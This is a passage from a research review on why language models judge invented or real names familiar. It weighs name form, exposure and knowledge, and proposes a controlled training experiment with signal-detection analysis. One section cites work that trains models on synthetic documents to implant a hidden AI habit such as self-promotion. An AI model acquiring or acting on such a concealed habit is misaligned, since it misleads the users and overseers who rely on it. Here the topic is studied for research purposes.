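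The amount of false text does not seem to determine how far separation falls. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on nearly 500,000 documents, about 50 times as many as each of the others. The documents covered 1,025 statements, most of them false, and the relevant statement appeared in the prompt before each document. This model's separation fell only to 0.842. Perhaps it learned to accept a statement when the prompt supplied it, instead of learning that strange things are generally true. Its training also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers, which may have helped preserve the separation.

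This result makes it harder to interpret experiments in which researchers teach a model facts about invented people and then ask it whether those people exist. The model might say yes because it has learned about them, or because the training has made it more likely to say yes about any name. Researchers can distinguish the two only by also testing invented names that were left out of the training.

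### The same person under another name

Changing the name is easier than changing the knowledge, because many people and things already have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* takes alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Its dataset, RedirectQA, combines 14,672 facts with alternative names for their subjects.

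A pilot test with Pythia 12B used 14,489 pairs of questions. With the usual name, the model answered 7,106 correctly, but it got 2,821 of these (40%) wrong with the alternative name. For example, it identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In another 608 pairs, it answered correctly only with the alternative name. All 13 models in the main test, including GPT-4o mini and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, were similarly inconsistent. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones from the same family.

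The weights must contain the fact about Guetta, or at least a strong association, since the model produces it for one of his names. Whether the model can retrieve it depends on which name the question uses. This fits the third view, in which recall can fail on its own. It also fits the knowledge view if the familiarity signal tracks only what the model can retrieve from a particular name, as it might in Che and Li's test with aliases.

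The researchers also examined whether accuracy depends on how often the particular name appears in the training text or on how often the person appears there under any name. The two frequencies are related, so they calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly accuracy is associated with one frequency after removing the influence of the other. They could do this only for the ten models whose training text is public, four of which are in the table.

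| Model | Usual name: mentions of the person | Usual name: mentions of the name | Alternative name: mentions of the person | Alternative name: mentions of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| OpenSciRef 1.7B | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

When the question used the person's usual name, the frequency of that name added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for all mentions of the person. With alternative names, the frequency of the name and the total mentions of the person usually both mattered. What a model reads about somebody under one name therefore seems to help it answer questions that use another, which would not happen if it learned about each string separately. This is evidence against a strict exposure account of *recall*, but familiarity could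 still depend on the string alone.

The correlations are also weak. A value of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The analysis covers only about one in seven of the dataset's name-fact pairs, because it left out names that an automatic search did not find in the training text. The results are observational, so another factor associated with fame could be responsible.

In a supplementary test, the researchers did ask Pythia 12B to judge the names themselves, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" The model accepted 33% of the true pairings and 29% of the false ones, so it could barely tell them apart. This might mean that it can use an alternative name without being able to say whose it is. But Pythia is an old model with no training as an assistant, and it may just be bad at yes-or-no questions.

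In RedirectQA, initialisms caused some of the most inconsistent answers. Longer versions of a name caused fewer, possibly because they often contain parts of the usual name. An initialism is usually rarer than the full name, has different tokens and gives fewer clues to what it stands for, and RedirectQA cannot show which of these differences makes a fact harder for a model to recall.

### Invented names with the letters of fictional ones

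The opposite approach is to keep the form of names roughly constant and vary the model's exposure to them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements about fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with statements about synthetic (newly invented) ones, such as the city of Eustapor. Neither kind exists, but a model has probably read about the fictional ones. As a group, the synthetic names had about the same mix of letter pairs as the fictional names. A second synthetic set matched the letter pairs of real names instead.

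A later paper, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), describes how the names in the second set were made. A program counts which letters tend to follow which others in real names of a given kind, then builds a new name by choosing each letter according to those counts. It produced Norminsk from the names of real cities and Alumil from those of real drugs. The method resembles using Ku and Pierrehumbert's letter-sequence formula in reverse, to generate names instead of rating them.

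The 2025 study gave 21 open models 100 fictional or synthetic statements as background, then asked whether a true statement, such as "Surat is in India", was true, false or neither. It did not ask the models whether they knew the names. The researchers counted how many true statements a model accepted without the background but no longer accepted with it. For statements about cities, the median model stopped accepting 51–53% after reading synthetic statements and 17–27% after fictional ones. For word definitions, the figures were 49–67% and 29–34%. The difference was less clear for medical treatments.

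If the models had responded only to letter patterns, fictional names and synthetic names with the same patterns should have had similar effects. The gap suggests that it matters whether a model has seen a name before, which favors exposure or knowledge over form. The result can't distinguish exposure from knowledge, because text that mentions Bikini Bottom often also explains what it is.

The names are also less alike in form than matching them by letter pairs suggests, because letter pairs take no account of whole words. "Bikini Bottom" consists of two English words, and its statement places it in the Pacific Ocean, which is real. The statement about Eustapor places it in "Oklanian", which is also invented. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that familiar words influence models more than wordlike spelling does, so familiar words could explain some of the gap even if the model recognized none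 of the fictional places.

Dies and colleagues checked their assumption about exposure by measuring the probability each model assigned to the words in the statements. The synthetic statements were the least probable, as expected. But as with the log-probabilities in PhantomBench, the difference could come from form as well as exposure.

A withdrawn belief is also hard to interpret here, because "neither true nor false" counted as a withdrawal, and a model that has just read 100 statements about unknown cities might give that answer more readily to any statement. The unfamiliar names would then have changed its criterion, as the false documents did in Qwen3 8B, but toward rejection. The models' internal states changed far less than their answers. When the researchers retrained a probe with the fictional or synthetic statements labeled as true, it withdrew fewer than 8% of the true statements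 in every subject, and the order of the two kinds of background was less consistent.

The 2026 paper does not repeat the comparison, because it has synthetic names but no fictional ones. It examines how well a belief holds up when the model considers it together with other things it does not reject. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, among beliefs with about the same probability, the less stable ones shifted more when a user challenged them, although the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. A model can therefore give two statements the same score but hold one more firmly than the other. The same may be true of two names that a model rates as equally familiar, but nobody has tested this with names matched for form.

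## A test that could separate form from knowledge

Researchers who invent the names and write the training text can vary all three suspected causes in one experiment. They assign each name at random to a kind of text, train a model on that text, and ask the model which names it knows. Because they control the training text about each name, they do not have to infer the model's exposure or knowledge from the name's fame.

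### Six kinds of name

A name in this experiment is either wordlike, such as Clutterine, or odd, such as Zxqvort. The training text either contains the name or leaves it out, and it either gives facts about the thing named or gives none. Two of the eight combinations are impossible, because a model cannot connect facts to a name that it never reads. The table shows which of the other six a model should find familiar under each view.

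| What the model reads | Name | Form view | Knowledge view | Exposure view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | wordlike | familiar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| Nothing | odd | unfamiliar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| The name without facts | wordlike | familiar | unfamiliar | familiar |
| The name without facts | odd | unfamiliar | unfamiliar | familiar |
| The name with facts | wordlike | familiar | familiar | familiar |
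| The name with facts | odd | unfamiliar | familiar | familiar |

Only the form view predicts that a wordlike name the model has never seen will seem familiar, and only the exposure view predicts that an odd name will seem familiar if the model has read it many times without learning anything about it. If knowing facts about a name adds to its familiarity beyond form and exposure, names the model knows facts about should seem more familiar than names it knows nothing about. If a model falls back on form only when it has no facts, wordlike names should seem much more familiar than odd ones when the model has never seen them, but only slightly more familiar when it knows facts about them.

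The comparison between names with and without facts is fair only if both appear equally often in the training data. Tong and colleagues gave each of their fictional people 40 training sentences, and the same number would work here. For a name without facts, all 40 would be like "The last word on the page was Clutterine." They should not mention that Clutterine is a drug, because that is a fact about it.

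An alias comes close to the impossible combination of a single exposure to a name and many facts about it. The model reads 40 sentences about a drug under one name and a single sentence that gives the drug a second name. Researchers can then compare the second name with a name that the model has read once without facts. Models often fail to connect facts to an alternative name, so the researchers would have to check that the model can give the facts when asked about the second name.

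### Training without making everything seem real

As a side effect, training on invented documents made Sutradhar and Roger's models more likely to call unrelated invented names real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues found the same effect in larger models (*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, 2026). They trained models on documents about an AI with a particular hidden habit, such as promoting itself, then measured the models' average belief in real things and in made-up ones such as "tavoxidine". The table gives the difference between the two averages in percentage points.

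| Model | Before training | After training the chat model directly | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 31 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 23 | 66 |

Nutter and colleagues' remedy is grafting, in which they train the base model and add the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. Grafted models believed in the things the documents described at least as strongly as directly trained models did, so grafting does not prevent learning. Putting a tag at the start of every training document also helped. In one test with Qwen3-14B, the tag lowered belief in made-up things from 59% to 28% without grafting and from 23% to 10% with grafting. However, it also weakened the habit the documents were meant to teach.

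The experiment should use grafting and compare all six kinds of name within the same trained model. A general tendency to answer yes would then raise the rate for every kind of name, and the differences between kinds would remain informative unless the rates came close to 100%. The experiment should also train three copies of the model and rotate the names, so that each name is unseen in one copy, appears without facts in another and appears with facts in the third. Any peculiarity of a name would then affect all three conditions equally. OLMo 3 would be a good choice because its training text is public, so researchers can search it for the names.

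### Making and checking the names

Invented drugs suit the experiment better than invented people, because almost any natural pair of first name and surname belongs to a real person. A letter-based program like the one that produced Norminsk and Alumil can generate wordlike names from real drug names. The researchers can then shuffle the letters of each wordlike name to make an odd one, score both with the letter-sequence formula, and keep only pairs whose scores clearly differ.

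Matching token count is harder, because tokenizers tend to break odd strings into more pieces. Researchers may have to exclude the strangest ones. They should also match how common the individual tokens are, since a preference for names with common tokens might reflect exposure to those tokens. But familiar tokens are one reason a name looks wordlike, so strict matching removes some of the effect of form along with the confound, which makes the estimate cautious.

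Raters who don't know the study's purpose can confirm that the two lists differ. They could use the five-point scale that Jung and Gonen gave their raters. It runs from strings that feel like an error, such as "Ppvyi", to strings that feel like a complete idea, such as "Purvity".

Next, the researchers need to check that the names do not already exist. Dies and colleagues compared their invented cities with a geographical database and their invented drugs and diseases with medical ones, then searched the web and several English word lists. They describe the names as intentionally unfamiliar but do not claim that none of them appears in any training text.

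Random assignment keeps accidental namesakes from biasing the comparison between training conditions, because each namesake is equally likely to end up in any of them. Namesakes can still bias the comparison between wordlike and odd names, because companies prefer natural-sounding names and are more likely to have used the wordlike ones already. Suppose a model accepts 2% of names without a real namesake and 90% of names with one. If 5% of the wordlike names and none of the odd ones have a namesake, the model will accept 6.4% of the wordlike names and 2% of the odd ones, even though form has no influence on its judgments.

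Researchers should therefore search equally hard for every name before they see any answers. If they looked up only the names the model accepted, they would excuse some of its false alarms without applying the same check to the names it rejected.

Asking a language model to write the names is quick but risky, because models overuse certain names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examined the characters in stories by 20 models. When a list of banned names kept the models from using familiar ones, they invented more names. In the German stories, the share of characters with a name from Berlin's register of newborns fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. A tested model may judge these invented names familiar because it tends to produce similar names to the model that wrote them, or because its training text already includes stories with those names.

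For the reasoning benchmark *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the fictitious names and then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models. They searched the web and Wikipedia for each name, and people reviewed the results. Those checks can find names that already exist, but they cannot show whether two related models favor the same kinds of names. Generating the names with a letter-based program avoids this problem.

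### What to ask the model

The main question should ask neutrally about the name, for example "Have you come across the name Clutterine before?" Asking whether Clutterine is real would favor the knowledge view, because the documents with facts treat the drug as real, while "The last word on the page was Clutterine" does not imply that it exists. The existence question is still useful as a second measure. A third question, which assumes the drug exists, such as "What do doctors prescribe Clutterine for?", would show whether familiarity leads the model to make up an answer. Each question belongs in a separate conversation so that one answer cannot influence the next.

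The wording of the question matters. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 ways of asking whether something is real and kept the seven that separated real from made-up things by more than 50 percentage points in both models. "Is {name} real or imaginary?" separated them by 92 points in Qwen3-14B and 85 in Llama 3.3 70B, while the unfinished sentence "In truth, {name} is" did not separate them at all. Researchers should choose their wordings using different names from those in the main test. Otherwise they may pick wordings that happen to make the model look best on the test names.

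### Giving credit for knowledge

The researchers also have to check that the model learned the facts. The best guide is NameRank, which Li and Shi released in July 2026 to measure how widely models know a person or thing. They put one open question to 36 models about each of 4,685 people and things, in the form "Tell me what you know about [name], who [context]", and told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognize the name. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then decided whether each answer contained at least one specific fact that was true, was not guessable and did not follow from the question. The score is the share of the 36 models that succeeded:

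NameRank(e) = (1/36) Σₘ rec(e, m)

Here rec(e, m) is 1 if the judge credits model m's answer about e, and 0 otherwise. If the judge credits four models' answers, the score is 0.11. The judge may use anything it knows to reject a claim, but it may credit only claims it can confirm.

Li and Shi's data show why judges that reward fluent writing are a serious risk. About a third of the answers that weren't refusals (43,831 of 128,349) earned no credit. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, these answers scored 0.80 against the reference text, compared with 0.88 for the credited ones, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. An earlier scoring rule, which rewarded answers for covering more of the reference text, had a related flaw. Scores seemed to rise when the question mentioned something the person had made, but the models were only repeating the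 hint. Under the stricter rule that replaced it, the hint lowered scores by 0.01 on average.

A lenient judge could even create a false effect of form. The name Clutterine suggests more to write about than Zxqvort does, which makes it easier for a model to produce a confident paragraph that the judge might mistake for knowledge.

Li and Shi ran the same procedure on fictional people, artifacts and papers to measure how well a model can score by guessing. The average score was 0.01 for the 41 people and artifacts, and 0.06 for the four papers, whose titles revealed their topics. These samples are small, and a test of form needs a better estimate of the score from guessing, because a drug's name can also reveal its class.

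In the training experiment, the researchers can assign facts to names at random, using facts that the names do not suggest, such as the city where a chemist first made the drug. They then ask the model about both the taught names and names it has not seen. Answers about unseen names can match the facts those names would have been assigned only by luck. If 3% of answers about unseen names match and 60% of answers about taught names do, the model has learned about 57% of the facts. The researchers should calculate the rate of lucky matches separately for wordlike and odd names.

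One judge should score all the answers, because models differ in how strictly they judge. When Li and Shi had other models judge a sample of 538 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with Gemini 94% of the time, but GPT-5.1 credited only 42% of the answers, compared with Gemini's 57%.

### A worked example

Suppose a trained model outputs "yes, I know it" at the following rates. A name is "seen" if it appeared in the model's training text and "unseen" otherwise.

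| Names | Yes, seen | Yes, unseen | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordlike | 90% | 45% | 1.41 | −0.58 |
| Odd | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |

For the wordlike names, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so sensitivity is 1.28 + 0.13 = 1.41 and the criterion is −½ × (1.28 − 0.13) = −0.58. For the odd names, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.15) is −1.04, so sensitivity is 1.56 and the criterion is 0.26.

Wordlike form makes this model much readier to say yes but barely changes its ability to tell seen names from unseen ones. Between wordlike and odd names, the criterion differs by 0.83 and sensitivity by only 0.15. The percentages alone might suggest that the model is worse at discriminating when names are wordlike, since the gap between seen and unseen names is 45 points for wordlike names and 55 for odd ones.

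This pattern would support both views. Exposure or knowledge must matter, because the model judges seen names familiar far more often than unseen names of the same form. Form must matter too, because the model judges 45% of the unseen wordlike names familiar but only 15% of the unseen odd ones.

### Readier to say yes, or more familiar

A lower criterion for wordlike names could mean that the model accepts them on less evidence, or that they produce a stronger familiarity signal, which is the form view. Yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish the two. The table shows two ways to produce the rates in the example, with the average signal for unseen odd names set to 0.

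| Names | Threshold | Average signal, unseen | Average signal, seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1.04 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Wordlike, if the threshold is lower | 0.13 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Wordlike, if form adds familiarity | 1.04 | 0.91 | 2.32 |

In both wordlike rows, the average signal is 0.13 below the threshold for unseen names, which gives 45%, and 1.28 above it for seen names, which gives 90%. The answers depend only on the distance between signal and threshold.

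The same ambiguity arises with people. *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments* reports an experiment with 26 participants in which both the familiarity of the items and instructions to answer more or less cautiously changed the standard measure of bias. The two effects were about equally large, so a change in the measure could have come from either one.

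Another weakness of the criterion c is that it depends on the hit rate. If learning facts raised the hit rate for odd names from 70% to 90%, c would fall from 0.26 to −0.12 even if the false-alarm rate for unseen names stayed at 15%. *Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory* instead uses λ = z(1 − F), which depends only on the false-alarm rate F and would stay at 1.04.

### What confidence ratings add

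If the model rates its confidence from 1 to 6, researchers can treat each step between ratings as a separate threshold and obtain five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. With an open model, researchers can instead set as many thresholds as they like on the normalized probability of "yes", which Fu and colleagues used.

The extra pairs show whether signals for seen names vary more than signals for unseen ones. The formula for d′ assumes that they vary equally. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions differed only in bias. The common measures, including d′, too often reported a difference in sensitivity. The measure they recommend is

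dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F)),

where s is the spread of the signals for unseen names divided by the spread for seen names. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. The value of s can reverse the conclusion of the worked example:

| s | dₐ, wordlike names | dₐ, odd names |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.39 |

Equal spread is unlikely. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separated their own right answers from wrong ones. Its estimates of s were below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, changed measured sensitivity as well as the criterion, so temperature can't be used to shift the criterion alone.

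Ratings still cannot show whether a name's form lowers the threshold for calling it familiar or adds familiarity, because all five rating thresholds could move together. A forced choice separates these possibilities better because it has no threshold for answering yes. The model is given two names it has never encountered, Clutterine and Zxqvort, and chooses which it is more likely to have come across. A consistent preference for Clutterine suggests that form adds familiarity, but it could also be a sensible guess when neither name is familiar to the model.

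### What internal measures add

With an open model, researchers can test whether form has an effect before the model begins to answer. They put the name before the question, so the model's state at the name cannot depend on the question. They then train a probe on that state to separate seen from unseen odd names, and apply it to unseen wordlike names. If the wordlike names score higher than the unseen odd names, form adds to the familiarity signal itself. If they score the same but the model still answers yes to them more often, the difference probably arises when the model turns that signal into an answer.

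A probe trained only on odd names might misread wordlike ones, so the researchers should repeat the test with a probe trained on wordlike names and tested on odd ones. They should also copy the model's state at a wordlike name into a run with an odd name and see whether the answer changes, because a model may not use everything a probe can detect. In Laubrock's study of whether models can tell AI-written text from human writing, probes separated the two well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round.

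Laubrock also varied the share of each kind of text stated in the prompt, which should move only the criterion. Raising the stated share of real names from 50% to 90% raises the odds from 1 to 9, so an ideal judge would add ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of answering yes to each name. Base models shifted less than they should have, and most chat models shifted more. Researchers could use the same method to find what changes inside a model when only the criterion moves, then check whether a wordlike name has a similar effect.

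### The regression and the number of names

A mixed-effects regression can analyze all six kinds of name together. It estimates the effect of each factor while allowing for the fact that answers about the same name, or from the same trained copy, tend to be alike:

z(P(yes)) = β₀ + β₁W + β₂E + β₃K + β₄WE + β₅WK + name + wording + copy

W is ½ for wordlike names and −½ for odd ones. E is 1 if the model has read the name, and K is 1 if it has also read facts about it. There is no EK term because the model never reads facts about a name without reading the name. The last three terms are random effects, which let yes answers be more common for some names, question wordings and copies than for others. The analysis should also let the effects of E and K vary between copies. Otherwise, a thousand names in a single training run would look like much stronger evidence than one run can provide.

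In the worked example, β₁, the effect of form on unseen names, is 0.91. The average sensitivity, β₂, is 1.48, and the difference in sensitivity between wordlike and odd names, β₄, is −0.15. Dong and colleagues draw a similar parallel in their work on tool use, where the slope of a model's yes rate corresponds to d′ and the point where the rate crosses one half corresponds to c.

The number of names needed depends on which effect the researchers want to detect. For a rate p based on n names, the variance of z(p) is about p(1 − p) / (n·φ²), where φ is the height of the bell curve at z(p). Adding this up over the four rates in the example gives a variance of 8.6/n for the difference in sensitivity. A study would need roughly the following numbers of names to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

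| True difference in d′ | Names in each cell |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 270 |
| 0.30 | 750 |
| 0.15 | 3,000 |

The effect of form on yes answers is much easier to detect. With 100 names in each cell, the 0.91 in the example would be more than four times its standard error. A reasonable plan is to use 900 wordlike and 900 odd names, divided equally among the three training conditions and rotated through three copies. Each cell then has 300 names per copy and 900 in total, which is enough to detect a difference in sensitivity of about 0.3. Training each copy twice would show how much the results vary from run to run.

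### Dropping the names that a model accepts

People who build test sets sometimes remove invented names that a model takes for real. In a study of false familiarity, this removes the errors that the study is meant to count.

Two studies from October 2026 screened their items in this way for other purposes. Nutter and colleagues were studying how training changes a model's beliefs, so they needed items that the original model judged correctly. They dropped five of their 156 candidates because Llama 3.3 70B misjudged them. Four of the five were made-up names that the model had leaned towards calling real. The original model's false-alarm rate on the final list is therefore zero by construction.

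Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied how false claims spread among AI agents. They wrote claims about nonexistent things, such as an invented seventh member of a pop group, and excluded any that the small model Qwen3-4B accepted. Of the claims that remained, the larger Qwen3-8B still accepted 9.1% of the most plausible and none of the impossible ones. If the screening mostly removed plausible claims, as seems likely, the difference between these two groups was larger before it.

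In the worked example, the model accepts 45 of 100 unseen wordlike names and 15 of 100 unseen odd ones. If screening with a related model removes two thirds of these accepted names and nothing else, the tested model then accepts 15 of the 70 remaining wordlike names (21%) and 5 of the 90 remaining odd ones (6%). The gap due to form shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16, and sensitivity appears to rise from 1.41 to 2.07 for wordlike names and from 1.56 to 2.12 for odd ones, even though the model has not changed.

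Researchers should fix the list of names before any model answers, using only the names' form and the searches for namesakes. Names whose facts the model failed to learn should stay on the list, because dropping them would leave the names that were easiest to learn, which may also be the most wordlike.

### Closed models

Outsiders cannot search the training text of most leading models and usually cannot train the models. They can still measure the effect of form, because that comparison needs only invented names, but strong models may reject nearly all of them. Li and Shi gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 684 pairs of names, each with one fictional name and one real name that the model knew, and asked the models which name they knew more about. The models preferred the fictional name only once. When both names were fictional, they answered "neither" at least 95% of the time.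 A test of form would have to remove that option or ask for fine-grained confidence ratings.

Exposure is harder to control. Dies and colleagues used fame as a substitute, assuming that models have read about well-known fictional places. Another approach is to use dates, because a model cannot have read a name that first appeared after its training data ended. Li and Shi compared models from before and after two long author lists were published, but newer models also recognized more names of every kind. Recognition of names on the DeepSeek-V3 technical report's author list rose by 0.11, while recognition of long-established names rose by 0.35. A test based on dates therefore needs established names as a control.

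Those author lists also come closest, in ordinary text, to showing a model names without facts about the people, since many of the people on them appear in few other places. Authors named in GPT-5's system card scored only 0.09 on NameRank, which measures knowledge of facts. Li and Shi did not test whether the models found the names familiar. An easy test of the exposure view would be to ask the models whether they find these names familiar, and to ask the same about invented names of similar form.

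Slightly altered real names make good controls because their form is almost the same as that of the originals. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) made one for each of 1,269 public figures to test image-generation models. They replaced each part of a name with the most similarly spelled name from Wikipedia that began with the same letter, so "Jodie Foster" became "Jolie Fuster". They then generated four portraits per name and measured how much the faces resembled one another and those for other names. These measures separated real from altered names with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. For the least famous tenth of the real names, the AUROCs were close to chance, at 0.41 to 0.56, so the method detects what a model has learned about a person rather than whether the person exists.

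Researchers should include invented names that are not close to any real one, because a language model given an altered name may answer about the original without saying so. With that precaution, the same idea works for text. Researchers could ask for a person's birth year in ten separate conversations and see whether the answers agree. Agreement would not prove knowledge, though, because a model could describe dimicillin as an antibiotic all ten times by inferring this from the ending "-cillin".
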